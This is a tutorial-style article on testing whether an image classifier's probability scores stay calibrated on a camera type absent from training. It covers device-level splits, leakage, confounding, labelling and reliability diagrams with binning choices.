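# Checking Classifier Calibration on a Camera Type Absent from Training

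## Classifier scores, probabilities and camera types

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as fox, badger or empty frame. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, whose parameters are fitted to labelled pictures during training. Along with the class, the network gives a score between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as a probability. They accept cases scored above 0.9 without checking, send doubtful ones to a human, or multiply the score by the loss a mistake would cause. These uses only work if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the classifier is right. For example, about 80% of the images scored 0.8 for "fox" should show a fox.

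A classifier that is calibrated on the cameras that took its training pictures can be badly miscalibrated on another camera type. A camera type is a make, model or class of camera whose lens, sensor and image processing can be treated as a group. The miscalibration is easy to miss because accuracy may still look acceptable.

### From logits to scores

The last layer of the network produces plain numbers called logits, which can take any value, positive or negative. With two classes there is a single logit z, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

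σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes 0.50, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of 4 becomes 0.98. With K classes there are K logits, and the softmax function turns them into K positive scores that add up to 1:

score for class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

These functions only give the scores the form of probabilities. For example, if the three logits for a picture are 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Doubling every logit for every picture changes this picture's scores to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00. Each picture keeps the same winning class, so accuracy does not change, but a user who read the scores as probabilities would be far more certain. The formula does not determine which set of scores, if either, matches the observed frequencies.

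Any link between a classifier's scores and actual frequencies comes from training, which adjusts the network to lower a loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for each picture is minus the logarithm of the score that the true class received. Cross-entropy is a "proper" loss: when an event happens 70% of the time, a score of 0.7 makes the average loss smallest. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network trained this way can still be miscalibrated, because training searches only among the functions that a given model can express. Many practitioners assume otherwise. In the paper's counterexample, one class has inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other between −1 and 3. From −1 to 1, either class is equally likely, so the right score is 0.5. Logistic regression (a sigmoid applied to a straight line)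 can only produce a smooth S-curve, and the curve with the lowest loss gives inputs just below 1 a score of about 0.8 for the second class, although only half of them belong to it.

Large networks can express far more than an S-curve, and they usually become miscalibrated for a different reason. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by pushing the scores for those images closer to 1. In one training run, on a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those same images got worse, because the network's scores were becoming less reliable as probabilities.

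That result is from 2017, and it no longer describes every network. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites evidence that recent models, especially those built without convolutions (layers that slide small filters across the picture), are among the best calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues suggest a reason: newer models train on so much data that lowering the loss on training images is nearly the same as lowering it on fresh ones. For deep networks this argument is plausible but heuristic. It also assumes that the fresh images come from the same source as the training images. Pictures from an unseen camera type contribute nothing to the loss, so a low loss does not guarantee that their scores will be well calibrated.

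### What calibration means exactly

Take two classes first. Let Y be 1 if an image belongs to the class of interest and 0 if it does not, and let S be the score. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value s that the score takes,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

In other words, among images with score s, the fraction that belong to the class is s. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) explains this with a meteorologist who forecasts a 0.7 chance of rain. A single day is not enough to check that forecast, so one has to collect the days on which the forecast was 0.7 and see whether it rained on about 70% of them. Similarly, a single image with a score of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it belongs to the class and by 0.7 if it does not, but ten such images are perfectly calibrated if seven belong, as Lane points out. Real scores seldom repeat exactly, so any check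 has to pool images with similar scores, as a reliability diagram does.

With many classes there is a choice to make. The commonest version, which Guo and colleagues use, looks only at the predicted class, the one with the highest score, and compares that score with accuracy:

P(predicted class is correct | its score = s) = s

Of 100 images whose predicted class scored 0.8, a calibrated classifier should get 80 right. Lane calls this version of calibration both "confidence" and "top-label" calibration. Gupta and Ramdas reserve "top-label" for a stricter condition, that score and accuracy should match separately for each predicted class. The difference matters, as their example of a classifier that gives every prediction a score of 0.6 shows. Half the time it predicts class 1 and is right in 20% of those cases; the other half it predicts class 2 and is always right. Overall accuracy is 60%,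 so the classifier passes the looser test, but the score is wrong for every user because users also know which class was predicted. Gupta and Ramdas found a milder mismatch in a real network that they tested on ten classes of small photographs. Among predictions scored between 0.5 and 0.6, average score and accuracy nearly agreed, but the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one of the classes and about 90% when it predicted another.

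Two further versions ignore which class won. Class-wise calibration requires each class's score, on its own, to match that class's frequency. Full multiclass calibration requires the whole list of scores to be right together. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, ranks it as the strongest version, and Gupta and Ramdas consider it infeasible to verify with even four or five classes. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (2022) explains that both the class-wise version and the looser top-label one reduce to the two-class definition. One picks an event, such as "this is a fox" or "the predicted class is correct", sets Y to 1 when it happens, and takes S to be the score for it. Which event to pick depends on the use. For example, an alarm that reacts only to foxes needs a trustworthy fox score, regardless of how the classifier scores badgers and cats.

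### Ranking is a separate matter

A classifier can rank images well and still give useless probabilities. The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a random image from the class scores higher than a random image from outside it, with ties counting as half.

In an example with twenty images, ten have a score of 0.8, and eight of those belong to the class. The other ten have a score of 0.2, and two of those belong. The scores are calibrated, and the AUROC is 0.80. Halving every score leaves the order of the images unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.80. But the scores are no longer calibrated, because images that score 0.4 belong to the class 80% of the time and images that score 0.1 belong 20% of the time. A user who acts on scores above 0.5 would have acted on ten images before the halving and would act on none after it.

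A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell the classes apart. If it gives all twenty images a score of 0.5, its scores match the true share of the class among them, but its AUROC drops to 0.50, the same as random guessing. So on a new camera, neither a good AUROC nor good calibration is evidence of the other.

### What differs between cameras

Calibration is defined using a probability, which has to be taken over a population of images. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* that calibration is a property of the classifier and the data distribution together, and that it can hold on one distribution and fail on another. Calling a classifier calibrated therefore makes little sense without saying what kind of images it is calibrated on. Changing the camera changes the images, sometimes in ways that nobody would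 notice by eye.

Light enters through a lens and falls on a sensor, usually behind a mosaic of colour filters. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours, reduces noise and compresses the file. In *Effect of Camera Choice on Image-Classification Inference*, Brown, Nguyen and Raj (2024) note that each of these parts has its own imperfections, which the processor only partly corrects.

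The lens can bend straight lines, fringe edges with colour or soften detail. The lens and sensor size together determine the field of view. A wide view makes the object smaller in the frame and brings in more background. Many networks shrink every picture to a small fixed size, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, so a small object may be left with very few pixels. Framing can affect accuracy considerably. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 pictures and photographed them again with one camera on automatic exposure. Zooming in from 28 to 70 millimetres raised average accuracy from 54% to 61%. Printing the pictures larger, without the zoom, raised it from 54% to 86%. Twenty pictures is a small sample, but a 32-point gain is hard to explain by chance.

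The sensor adds noise, most visibly in poor light. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), give the everyday example of a grainy smartphone photo taken in the dark. Exposure may matter more than noise. *RawVLA* (2026) varied exposure, noise, colour, tone and bit depth one at a time in simulated camera images. Exposure had the largest effect, and performance collapsed at both extremes. The networks were controlling robots, so the ranking may not hold for image classifiers.

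*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) gives direct evidence of how colour processing and compression affect classifiers. When unprocessed files from two phones were developed with two different programs, accuracy was 50% with one program and 55% with the other, and 14% of the images were classified correctly in one version but incorrectly in the other. Saving pictures at three levels of JPEG compression barely changed accuracy, which stayed between 54% and 54.5%, but 7.6% of the images were classified correctly at some levels and incorrectly at others.

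Switching to infrared is a bigger change than any of these. Many wildlife and security cameras use near-infrared light at night and record grey pictures, which lack colour cues and make some dark fabrics look pale. A thermal camera records emitted heat, and its pictures resemble daylight photographs even less.

Differences too slight for a person to see can also reach the network's internal representation, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 pretrained networks. They masked 95% of each photograph, so that hardly any content was left, and trained a simple classifier to guess the camera's manufacturer from the representation. With some networks, the guesses were right more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. They also photographed 730 objects and scenes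 with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, and tested whether each network could match the two pictures of the same thing. One network that was nearly perfect at this fell below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same camera type as the picture to be matched, because similarity of camera competed with similarity of content. The study did not look at calibration, but if the camera leaves a trace in the representation, there is no reason to expect the scores to be free of it.

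### The same objects through different cameras

The direct way to isolate the camera's effect is to photograph the same things with several cameras. Cidon and colleagues did this with five phones on a mount in front of a computer screen. Accuracy varied only from 59% to 64% across the phones, yet for 14% to 17% of the images, the classifier was right on at least one phone's picture and wrong on another's. Most of these images had low scores either way, as one would expect of borderline cases, but a noticeable group scored very high with one phone and low with another.

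Brown and colleagues photographed five real drinking vessels with six webcams from different makers, with fields of view from 55 to 90 degrees. They placed the vessels at five distances against three backgrounds and used every resolution each webcam offered. They kept the lighting as constant as they could and shuffled the order of the cameras. They then ran the resulting 4,650 images through ResNet-18, a small standard network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Two of those classes are "cup" and "coffee mug", and the researchers tested whether the network's choice between them depended on the webcam.

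Against a plain background, the predicted class mostly did not change with the camera. To set aside the effect of field of view, Brown and colleagues compared three webcams with similar views, in pairs, on 150 matching images per background. The predicted class agreed for 81% to 86% of the images against the plain background, but for only 37% to 51% against the busiest one. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, fell from about 0.5 to between 0.25 and 0.43. One object photographed against the busy background would have been recognisable to a person as a drinking vessel in every picture. The network called it a cup in 58% of one webcam's pictures and never a mug, but with another webcam it called it a cup in 2% and a mug in 40%.

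The plain background may be the more informative case for calibration. There, the classifier usually predicted the same class for all three webcams, but the gap between the cup and mug scores differed markedly between webcams. Checking only the predicted labels would have missed this difference.

The experiment was small, with one network and five vessels. The 150 images per background show only 25 arrangements, each photographed at six resolutions. Brown and colleagues did not measure calibration. They could not have done so for cups against mugs, because they considered that distinction subjective and declined to label the vessels, and without true labels there are no frequencies to compare with the scores. They did show that swapping the webcam is enough to change the scores, and sometimes the predicted class.

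### Three things that can change with the camera

In a laboratory only the camera changes. In use, a new camera tends to bring other changes along, and the general name for any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives is distribution shift. Three kinds matter for calibration:

- The appearance of the images can change, so that the same scene reaches the network as different pixels.
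- The prevalence can change, meaning the share of images that truly belong to the class, as when a more sensitive motion trigger fills a wildlife camera with empty frames.
- The relation between image and label can change, as when a coarse sensor blurs away hairline cracks and a surface that looks sound in the picture is therefore cracked more often.

Changes in equipment, prevalence and patient population often occur together. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) list the shifts in the eight image collections they used for testing. Only the scanner changes in one set of mammograms. In the chest X-rays and retinal photographs, all three change at once, so any of them could cause a drop in calibration.

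## Building a test set from an unseen camera type

To find out whether users can trust the scores on a new camera type, a tester needs labelled pictures from a camera type that was not used to build the classifier. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, state the general rule that whatever will be new when a model goes into use, whether a patient, a device or a hospital, must also be new in the test. Repeating a test that breaks this rule does not fix it, even if the results agree closely, because every run measures performance on familiar cameras.

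### Deciding what counts as one camera type

The cameras held out for testing should reflect the change that users expect. A clinic that plans to replace one brand of retinal camera with another should hold out a whole brand. A wildlife project buying more units of a model it already owns only needs to hold out some units.

A product name does not always identify a single camera type. Cidon and colleagues cite reports that phones sold under one model name can contain different image processors. One device can also produce quite different pictures in different modes, such as colour by day and infrared by night, so a mode may have to count as a separate type. If it is unclear whether two models belong to the same type, treating them as one is safer, because otherwise a camera nearly identical to the held-out one may remain in the training data.

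Some datasets don't record which camera took each photograph. EyePACS, a public collection of almost 89,000 retinal photographs, had no camera labels until Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, inferred the camera brand for each photograph and sorted the collection into five brands. Mistakes in this kind of sorting can put photographs from the held-out camera in the training set, which makes the test easier than it should be.

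### Splitting by device, not by image

The usual way to divide a collection is to shuffle all the pictures and deal them out to a training set, a validation set (on which developers compare versions of the model) and a test set. Every camera then supplies pictures to all three. Wojcik, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCam*, divided the same 33,668 traffic-surveillance pictures both ways:

| Set | Split by image | Split by device |
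|---|---|---|
| Training | 20,200 images, 612 devices | 20,914 images, 368 devices |
| Validation | 6,734 images, the same 612 devices | 6,477 images, 122 other devices |
| Test | 6,734 images, the same 612 devices | 6,277 images, a further 122 devices |

They trained one network to judge whether two pictures came from the same device. It was right for 98.1% of the test pairs under the image-level split and 93.8% under the device-level split. A second network, which read number plates, got 95.3% of plates right under the first split and 93.4% under the second. The share of misread plates therefore rose by two fifths, from 4.7% to 6.6%. On plates labelled illegible in the dataset, accuracy fell from 66% to 56%.

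Wojcik and colleagues define a device by where it is installed, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar streets. Their device-level split also doesn't guarantee that the camera type is unseen, because one device of a model can be in the training set and another in the test set. Testing on an unseen type requires excluding every device of that type from the training set.

### Keeping near-duplicates together

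Some cameras, such as camera traps triggered by heat or motion, take pictures in bursts. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) presents a collection in which each trigger produced up to five frames, about a second apart. Neighbouring frames often show the same animal in almost the same pose. If one frame is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the network has already trained on a nearly identical image with the same label, so it tends to give the right class a score near 1. An overconfident classifier then looks well calibrated, because its extreme scores are nearly all correct.

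Splitting related images at random can greatly inflate a test score. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, mainly studied liver scans, but they also tested networks on small patches of tissue images, many of which came from the same patient. With a general-purpose network, a random split of the patches gave an AUROC of 0.998 for recognising tumours. Keeping each patient's patches on the same side of the split lowered it to 0.849. For two networks pretrained on tissue images, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.015, so the size of the error depends on the network as well as on the split.

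A burst comes from a single camera, so holding out a whole camera type keeps bursts from being split between the training and test sets. Duplicates can still end up in both sets when two cameras photographed the same patient or animal, or when two public collections overlap. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which describes a wildlife alert system, reports a thorough check for duplicates. The system's developers looked for identical files, then used software to find similar-looking pictures, which flagged 7,042 candidate pairs or near-matches. They compared the pixels and inspected the pictures by eye, and found that none were duplicates.

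Bursts also make a test set look bigger than it is. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recording from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent units for any claim about new people. Similarly, 600 frames from 30 bursts provide much less information than 600 separate encounters would.

### Keeping the held-out camera out of development

Removing a camera from the training set is not enough, because developers also use pictures to decide when to stop training, choose between candidate models, and sometimes recalibrate the finished model. Early stopping ends training when results on the validation set no longer improve, and recalibration adjusts the model's scores to match observed frequencies. Each of these steps tunes the classifier to the pictures used, so Baygin and colleagues count pictures used for early stopping or for choosing settings as development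 data.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes three ways to choose between models. Developers can use spare pictures from the training cameras, leave out each training camera in turn, or use pictures from the test camera, though the test then no longer measures performance on an unseen camera. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites a benchmark on which specialised training methods lost most of their advantage once developers could no longer use the test data to choose models.

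With enough camera types, a tester can reserve one for validation and another for the test. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, takes its training, validation and test pictures from different individual camera traps. Beery and colleagues trained on ten of their 20 locations and, to measure performance at unseen locations, used one of the rest for validation and nine for testing. Several test cameras also help if test information leaks into model selection, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), because it is harder to fit a model to several test sets at once than to one.

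Information about the test camera can also leak in through earlier development work. Pritha and colleagues tested on each of three scanners in turn, but they had developed their methods by training on two of them and checking results on the third, B2. Their main network later recognised cirrhosis on B2 better when B2 was held out (AUROC 0.717) than when its images were used in training (0.587), the reverse of what one would expect. B2 had only 73 examinations, so chance may have contributed, but the result fits their explanation that their earlier choices already suited B2.

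If the software standardises brightness, it should use the average from the training pictures alone. Some methods instead standardise each camera's pictures separately, which requires a batch of unlabelled pictures from the held-out camera. This is a fair test only if users of a new camera will also collect such a batch before relying on any scores.

Pictures used for recalibration should also come from camera types seen in training, and none of them should appear in any test set. Recalibrating with pictures from the new camera type is a separate experiment, and the tester has to split those pictures again into a recalibration set and a test set.

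### A comparison set from the familiar cameras

If scores on the held-out camera are ten points too high, the new camera may not be the cause, because scores on the familiar cameras may be ten points too high as well. The tester therefore needs a second test set from the familiar cameras, with the same cropping, exclusions and labelling rules. The two sets should also cover similar periods. Beery and colleagues trained on pictures from even days and tested familiar locations on odd days, because splitting the collection at a single date introduced seasonal changes in plants and animals.

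*WILDS* points out that pictures from the new source may also be harder to classify or measure. For example, wheat heads are harder to count in photographs of dense fields. Harder pictures lower accuracy but need not harm calibration, because a classifier can give them suitably low confidence scores. The tester would still want to know whether a better-prepared model could handle them.

*WILDS* recommends training another model with some of the new source's pictures mixed in, then testing it on the rest. Pritha and colleagues made such a comparison by measuring how often a model correctly ordered two patients from the same scanner by disease severity. Their main network ordered 75% of pairs correctly when every scanner had supplied training data, and 65% when the test scanner was held out. This suggests that the held-out images could be ranked, and that most of the drop probably came from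 the missing scanner. A drawback of this approach is that the extra model needs a good number of labelled pictures from the new camera.

### The EMBED mammography split

Roschewitz and colleagues put most of these steps together in a split of EMBED, a public collection of mammograms. The task is to sort breast density into four classes. They trained on ordinary two-dimensional images from one scanner model, the Selenia Dimensions, and kept everything else for testing:

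| Use | Source | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Selenia Dimensions, 2D | 169,758 |
| Validation | Selenia Dimensions, 2D | 43,055 |
| Familiar test set | Selenia Dimensions, 2D | 52,975 |
| Held-out scanner | Senographe Essential | 12,218 |
| Held-out scanner | Senograph 2000D | 13,268 |
| Held-out scanner | Lorad Selenia | 10,515 |
| Held-out scanner | Senographe Pristina | 498 |
| Held-out scanner | Clearview CSm | 8,128 |
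| Held-out image type | Selenia Dimensions, C-view | 108,369 |

These devices are X-ray machines, but the design also works for cameras because it depends only on knowing which device and which kind of processing produced each picture. Like cameras, X-ray machines have a detector and software that turns the detector's signal into an image, and both can vary from model to model.

The last row separates processing from hardware. C-view, from the manufacturer Hologic, is a synthetic image that software computes from a series of X-ray views. *A multi-reconstruction study of breast density estimation using Deep Learning* (2022) shows that C-view images have a different range of brightness from ordinary mammograms. *A Multi-site Study of a Breast Density Deep Learning Model* (2020) compares an ordinary and a synthetic image of the same breast under the same compression, and the two visibly differ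 in texture and contrast. The nearest equivalent in a phone is a night mode that merges several exposures into one picture. A tester who grouped pictures by device alone would miss this change in processing.

The held-out sources vary widely in size. C-view supplies 71% of the images, so a single result for all of them would mostly describe C-view. Each source therefore needs its own result. The Senographe Pristina has only 498 images, which may represent about 125 examinations, since a routine examination produces four. The next section discusses how many labelled images a calibration test needs.

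Anyone copying the design should assign patients to training or testing before sorting the images by type. Otherwise a woman's ordinary mammogram may be in the training set and the synthetic image of the same breast in the test set.

### Rotating the held-out camera type

When several camera types are available, the tester can hold out each one in turn, training on the others and testing on the one left out. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) describes this procedure for 13 CT scanners that imaged an artificial body. It also varies the number of training scanners from one to twelve, which shows whether a more varied training set helps. Each turn produces a new model, so the rotation tests the method for building a classifier. If the developers then train a final model on all the types, they have no unseen type left to test it on.

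Rotation can also expose mistakes. Pritha and colleagues had a second model that predicted cirrhosis from measurements of the liver's shape and texture. Its AUROC on B2 was 0.726 when all three scanners supplied training data, but 0.171, far worse than guessing, when B2 was held out. They traced the gap to a cropping error that had replaced most of the measurements with zeros in 115 of the 460 examinations. On the other two scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so the model had learned to treat zeros as a sign of disease. On B2, none of the 22 affected patients had it. After the error was fixed, the AUROC on B2 was 0.568 with all three scanners in training and 0.519 with B2 held out, so part of the original 0.726 had come from the error.

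Results can differ widely between held-out camera types. *AdvBlur* (2025) reports that networks trained on one brand of retinal camera in EyePACS correctly classified 67% of the pictures from one unseen brand and 82% of those from another. These figures are accuracies, but there is no reason to expect calibration to vary less. A tester who had held out only one of those brands could not have known which result the next new brand would resemble.

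Testing on one held-out camera type can prove that the scores are not reliable on every camera. If the scores hold up on that type, they may still fail on the next, which may differ more from the training cameras. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, cites the argument that passing one external test does not establish that a model works elsewhere, and that each new site should run its own test. Testing on many held-out devices gives stronger evidence. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that the camera-trap data in *WILDS* include 48 test traps that contributed nothing to training. *WILDS* allotted the traps at random, so the spread of results across the 48 is a reasonable guide to results on another trap from the same pool, but not much of a guide to results on a thermal camera.

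### When more than the camera changes

A new camera tends to come with other changes, such as a new site, different subjects or different labellers. These cause confounding, because the tester cannot tell which change moved the scores. *PRNU-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for identifying individual cameras, gives the example of one device whose pictures all come from a holiday in Rome and another whose pictures come from an office in New York.

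Yang and colleagues also had a private collection of retinal photographs from more than 20 hospitals. They trained on one camera brand and tested on that brand and four others. Diabetic eye disease serious enough for a referral appeared in 31% of the test pictures from the training brand, and in 65%, 55%, 64% and 38% of those from the other brands. A classifier calibrated on pictures that are 31% positive will tend to give scores that are too low on a set that is 65% positive, even if the cameras are identical.

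Confounding does no harm if the tester only wants to know whether the scores are calibrated at one clinic with its new camera. The tester can sample pictures from that clinic and check them as they are. Confounding becomes a problem when someone wants to attribute the error to the camera, or to apply the result at another clinic that uses the same camera.

**Photographing the same subjects with both cameras** is the cleanest remedy, because the true labels and prevalence then stay the same. *SCORPION* (2025) does this for microscopy, with 48 tissue slides, each digitised by five scanners. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers scanned the same people at several sites. They needed these repeat scans to separate differences in equipment from differences in whom each site had recruited. Both were about as large as the effects of the psychiatric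 disorders they were studying.

The Fundus Camera Paired dataset contains 415 pairs of retinal photographs of 227 patients, each pair taken with a high-end and a portable camera. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) collected it for *Camera Adaptation for Fundus-Image-Based CVD Risk Estimation*. Their unadapted network's predictions of cardiovascular risk agreed poorly between the two cameras, with an R² of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because they had no information about the patients' actual risk, the dataset can be used to test whether predictions agree between cameras, but not whether they are correct. One of the methods they compared reached an R² of 1 because its output had collapsed and contained no useful information about the patients.

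Paired pictures with true labels would solve that problem, but two others remain. Results can vary even with a single camera. Cidon and colleagues took two pictures of a water bottle moments apart without touching the phone in between, and the network classified one as a water bottle and the other as a bubble. A tester should therefore take repeat shots with each camera to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for a camera effect. Paired sessions also tend to be small and carefully run, so they may be a poor guide to how a portable camera performs in a busy clinic.

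**Matching on site and prevalence** works with existing pictures. The tester looks for sites that use both cameras, then selects pictures so that each camera has the same share of positives. Because calibration depends on prevalence, the tester should adjust the new camera's set to match the familiar camera's. For the brand with 65% positives, that would mean keeping all 1,282 negative pictures but only about 570 of the 2,403 positives, which discards half the set.

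Matching two datasets controls only for variables that were recorded. Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, used brain scans of 296 people from each of two studies, matched the groups on age and sex, and processed the scans carefully. Both studies had used scanners from the same manufacturer with very similar settings. A simple classifier given the scans themselves still identified the study with at least 97% accuracy. Another classifier predicted sex after the researchers had removed differences in brain size. It was right for 78% of people in one study when trained on that study, but for only 62% when trained on the other. The scanners are the most likely cause, but the volunteers may also have differed in ways other than age and sex.

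**Reweighting** keeps every picture but counts some more than others. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) describes it as a correction for training, and the same arithmetic works on a test set. Each class gets a weight equal to its share in the target mix divided by its share in the available pictures. Adjusting the brand with 65% prevalence to match the training brand's 31% would mean counting each positive picture as about 0.48 of a picture and each negative as about 2.

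This removes the effect of prevalence only if the camera is the only difference between the two groups' positive pictures, and between their negative pictures. If one hospital sees more advanced disease, its positive pictures contain a different mix of cases, and a single weight per class cannot correct for that. Weights also cannot supply kinds of picture that are missing altogether. *Causality matters in medical imaging* also finds no clear statistical solution when two sites label the same picture differently, so somebody may have to relabel the pictures.

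### Labelling the test pictures

A calibration check compares scores with labels, so errors in the labels look like errors in the scores. Label errors are more likely with a poor camera, because its pictures are harder for people to judge too. The best labels come from evidence independent of the picture under test, such as a physical inspection, a laboratory result or a better photograph of the same subject. Beery and colleagues describe how biologists who cannot identify an animal in one frame often look at a clearer frame from the same burst and then follow the animal through the sequence.

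The test labels are reliable only if the labeller checks each frame. *Accuracy on the Line* traces many label errors in the *WILDS* camera-trap data to labels that apply to a whole motion event, even though some of its frames may be empty. If an empty frame is labelled "deer", a classifier that correctly gives "deer" a low score appears to be wrong.

Dropping pictures that nobody can grade makes the classifier's results look better than they should. The dropped pictures are likely to be dark, blurred or badly framed, and the classifier will still score such pictures in use unless a quality check stops them. A weak camera produces more of them than a good one, so dropping them also hides part of the difference between the two. Exclusions can be large. Lin and colleagues kept 41,530 of 58,700 people from a large British health study after checking image quality and clinical records. If a better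 source for the label exists, the tester should use it and keep the picture. Otherwise, the tester should report the number of ungradable pictures for each camera and the scores the classifier gave them.

Labellers should not see the classifier's score. Someone who sees that a blurred shape scored 0.95 for "fox" is more likely to call it a fox, which biases the labels towards the scores and makes calibration look better than it is. The same people should label both test sets under the same written rules, with pictures from the two cameras shuffled together. The rules have to settle ambiguous cases in advance. Cidon and colleagues accepted both "wine bottle" and "red wine" for a bottle of red wine, and judged only the foreground object when a picture contained several.

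## Drawing a reliability diagram and measuring miscalibration

Once the test pictures have scores and labels, testers usually check whether the two agree by drawing a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of the class against the score. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on or near the diagonal, where frequency and score are equal.

The example from here on is an invented detector that scores how likely each photograph from a wildlife camera is to contain an animal. The tester has 1,000 labelled photographs from a familiar camera and 1,000 from a held-out camera. The detector gives only five different scores (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), which keeps the arithmetic short.

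### Building the diagram

The tester starts with a table with one row per photograph. Each row holds the score, the label (1 if there is an animal, 0 if not), the camera, the site and the capture event (the burst of frames from a single trigger). The diagram doesn't show site or event, but the tester needs them later to work out how precise the diagram is. The scores should keep all their decimal places, because rounding 0.997 to 1.00 changes a 0.3% predicted chance of error to zero.

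Next, the tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and sorts the photographs into them by score. Five bins of width 0.2 suit the example, since each then holds one of the five scores. For each bin, the tester calculates the mean score and the observed frequency, the share of its photographs that contain an animal. On the held-out camera, 300 photographs scored 0.9 and 204 of them contained an animal, so the observed frequency is 0.68. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

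| Score | Familiar: images | With animal | Observed frequency | Held-out: images | With animal | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 30 | 0.10 (0.07–0.13) | 250 | 55 | 0.22 (0.17–0.27) |
| 0.3 | 150 | 48 | 0.32 (0.25–0.39) | 150 | 54 | 0.36 (0.28–0.44) |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 (0.40–0.60) | 150 | 69 | 0.46 (0.38–0.54) |
| 0.7 | 150 | 102 | 0.68 (0.61–0.75) | 150 | 84 | 0.56 (0.48–0.64) |
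| 0.9 | 300 | 267 | 0.89 (0.85–0.93) | 300 | 204 | 0.68 (0.63–0.73) |

Each bin becomes one point, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical one. Some software puts the point at the centre of the bin instead, which can misrepresent the gap between score and frequency. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* gives an example in which the bin from 0 to 0.1 has a mean score of 0.02 and an observed frequency of 0.08. The true gap is 0.06, but a reader who measured from the bin's centre, at 0.05, would see a gap of 0.03.

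On the familiar camera, all five points lie within 0.02 of the diagonal. On the held-out camera, the observed frequency rises only from 0.22 to 0.68 as the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The line through these points is flatter than the diagonal, as expected from an overconfident classifier.

The diagram also needs the number of images in each bin, usually as a small bar chart underneath, because a point based on 12 images otherwise looks as solid as one based on 300. A vertical line through each point can show its confidence interval. For an observed frequency f in a bin of n images, the standard approximation is

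f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f) / n)

For the top bin on the held-out camera, this gives 0.68 ± 0.05, or about 0.63 to 0.73. The score of 0.9 is far above that range. The approximation is unreliable in small bins and when the observed fraction is near 0 or 1. If all 20 images in a bin contain an animal, it gives an interval of zero width. Wilson's method, which most statistics packages offer, gives 0.84 to 1 for the same bin.

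Each camera should have its own diagram, with the same axes and bins. Pooling the two cameras in the example would give the top bin an observed frequency of 0.785, which is wrong for both. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed six measures of calibration and still concluded that a plot with confidence intervals is the key tool, because a model can overestimate in one range of scores and underestimate in another.

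### Choosing the bins

The five bins above were easy to choose because the detector gives only five scores. With continuous scores, the tester has to decide how many bins to use and where to put their edges. Researchers have not agreed on either, though most use 10, 15 or 20 bins.

The choice of bins can change the diagram a great deal. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The three diagrams looked drastically different, and one had a sharp spike that came from a bin with few forecasts. The researchers point out that such instability can occur in large datasets too.

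**Equal-width bins** are easy to read, and their edges stay the same from one camera to the next. But neural networks tend to give many scores near 0 or 1, which can leave few images in the middle bins. If 900 of 1,000 scores lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, the middle eight of ten bins share the remaining 100 images, about 12 each. The intervals there would be so wide that the tester could learn almost nothing from the points.

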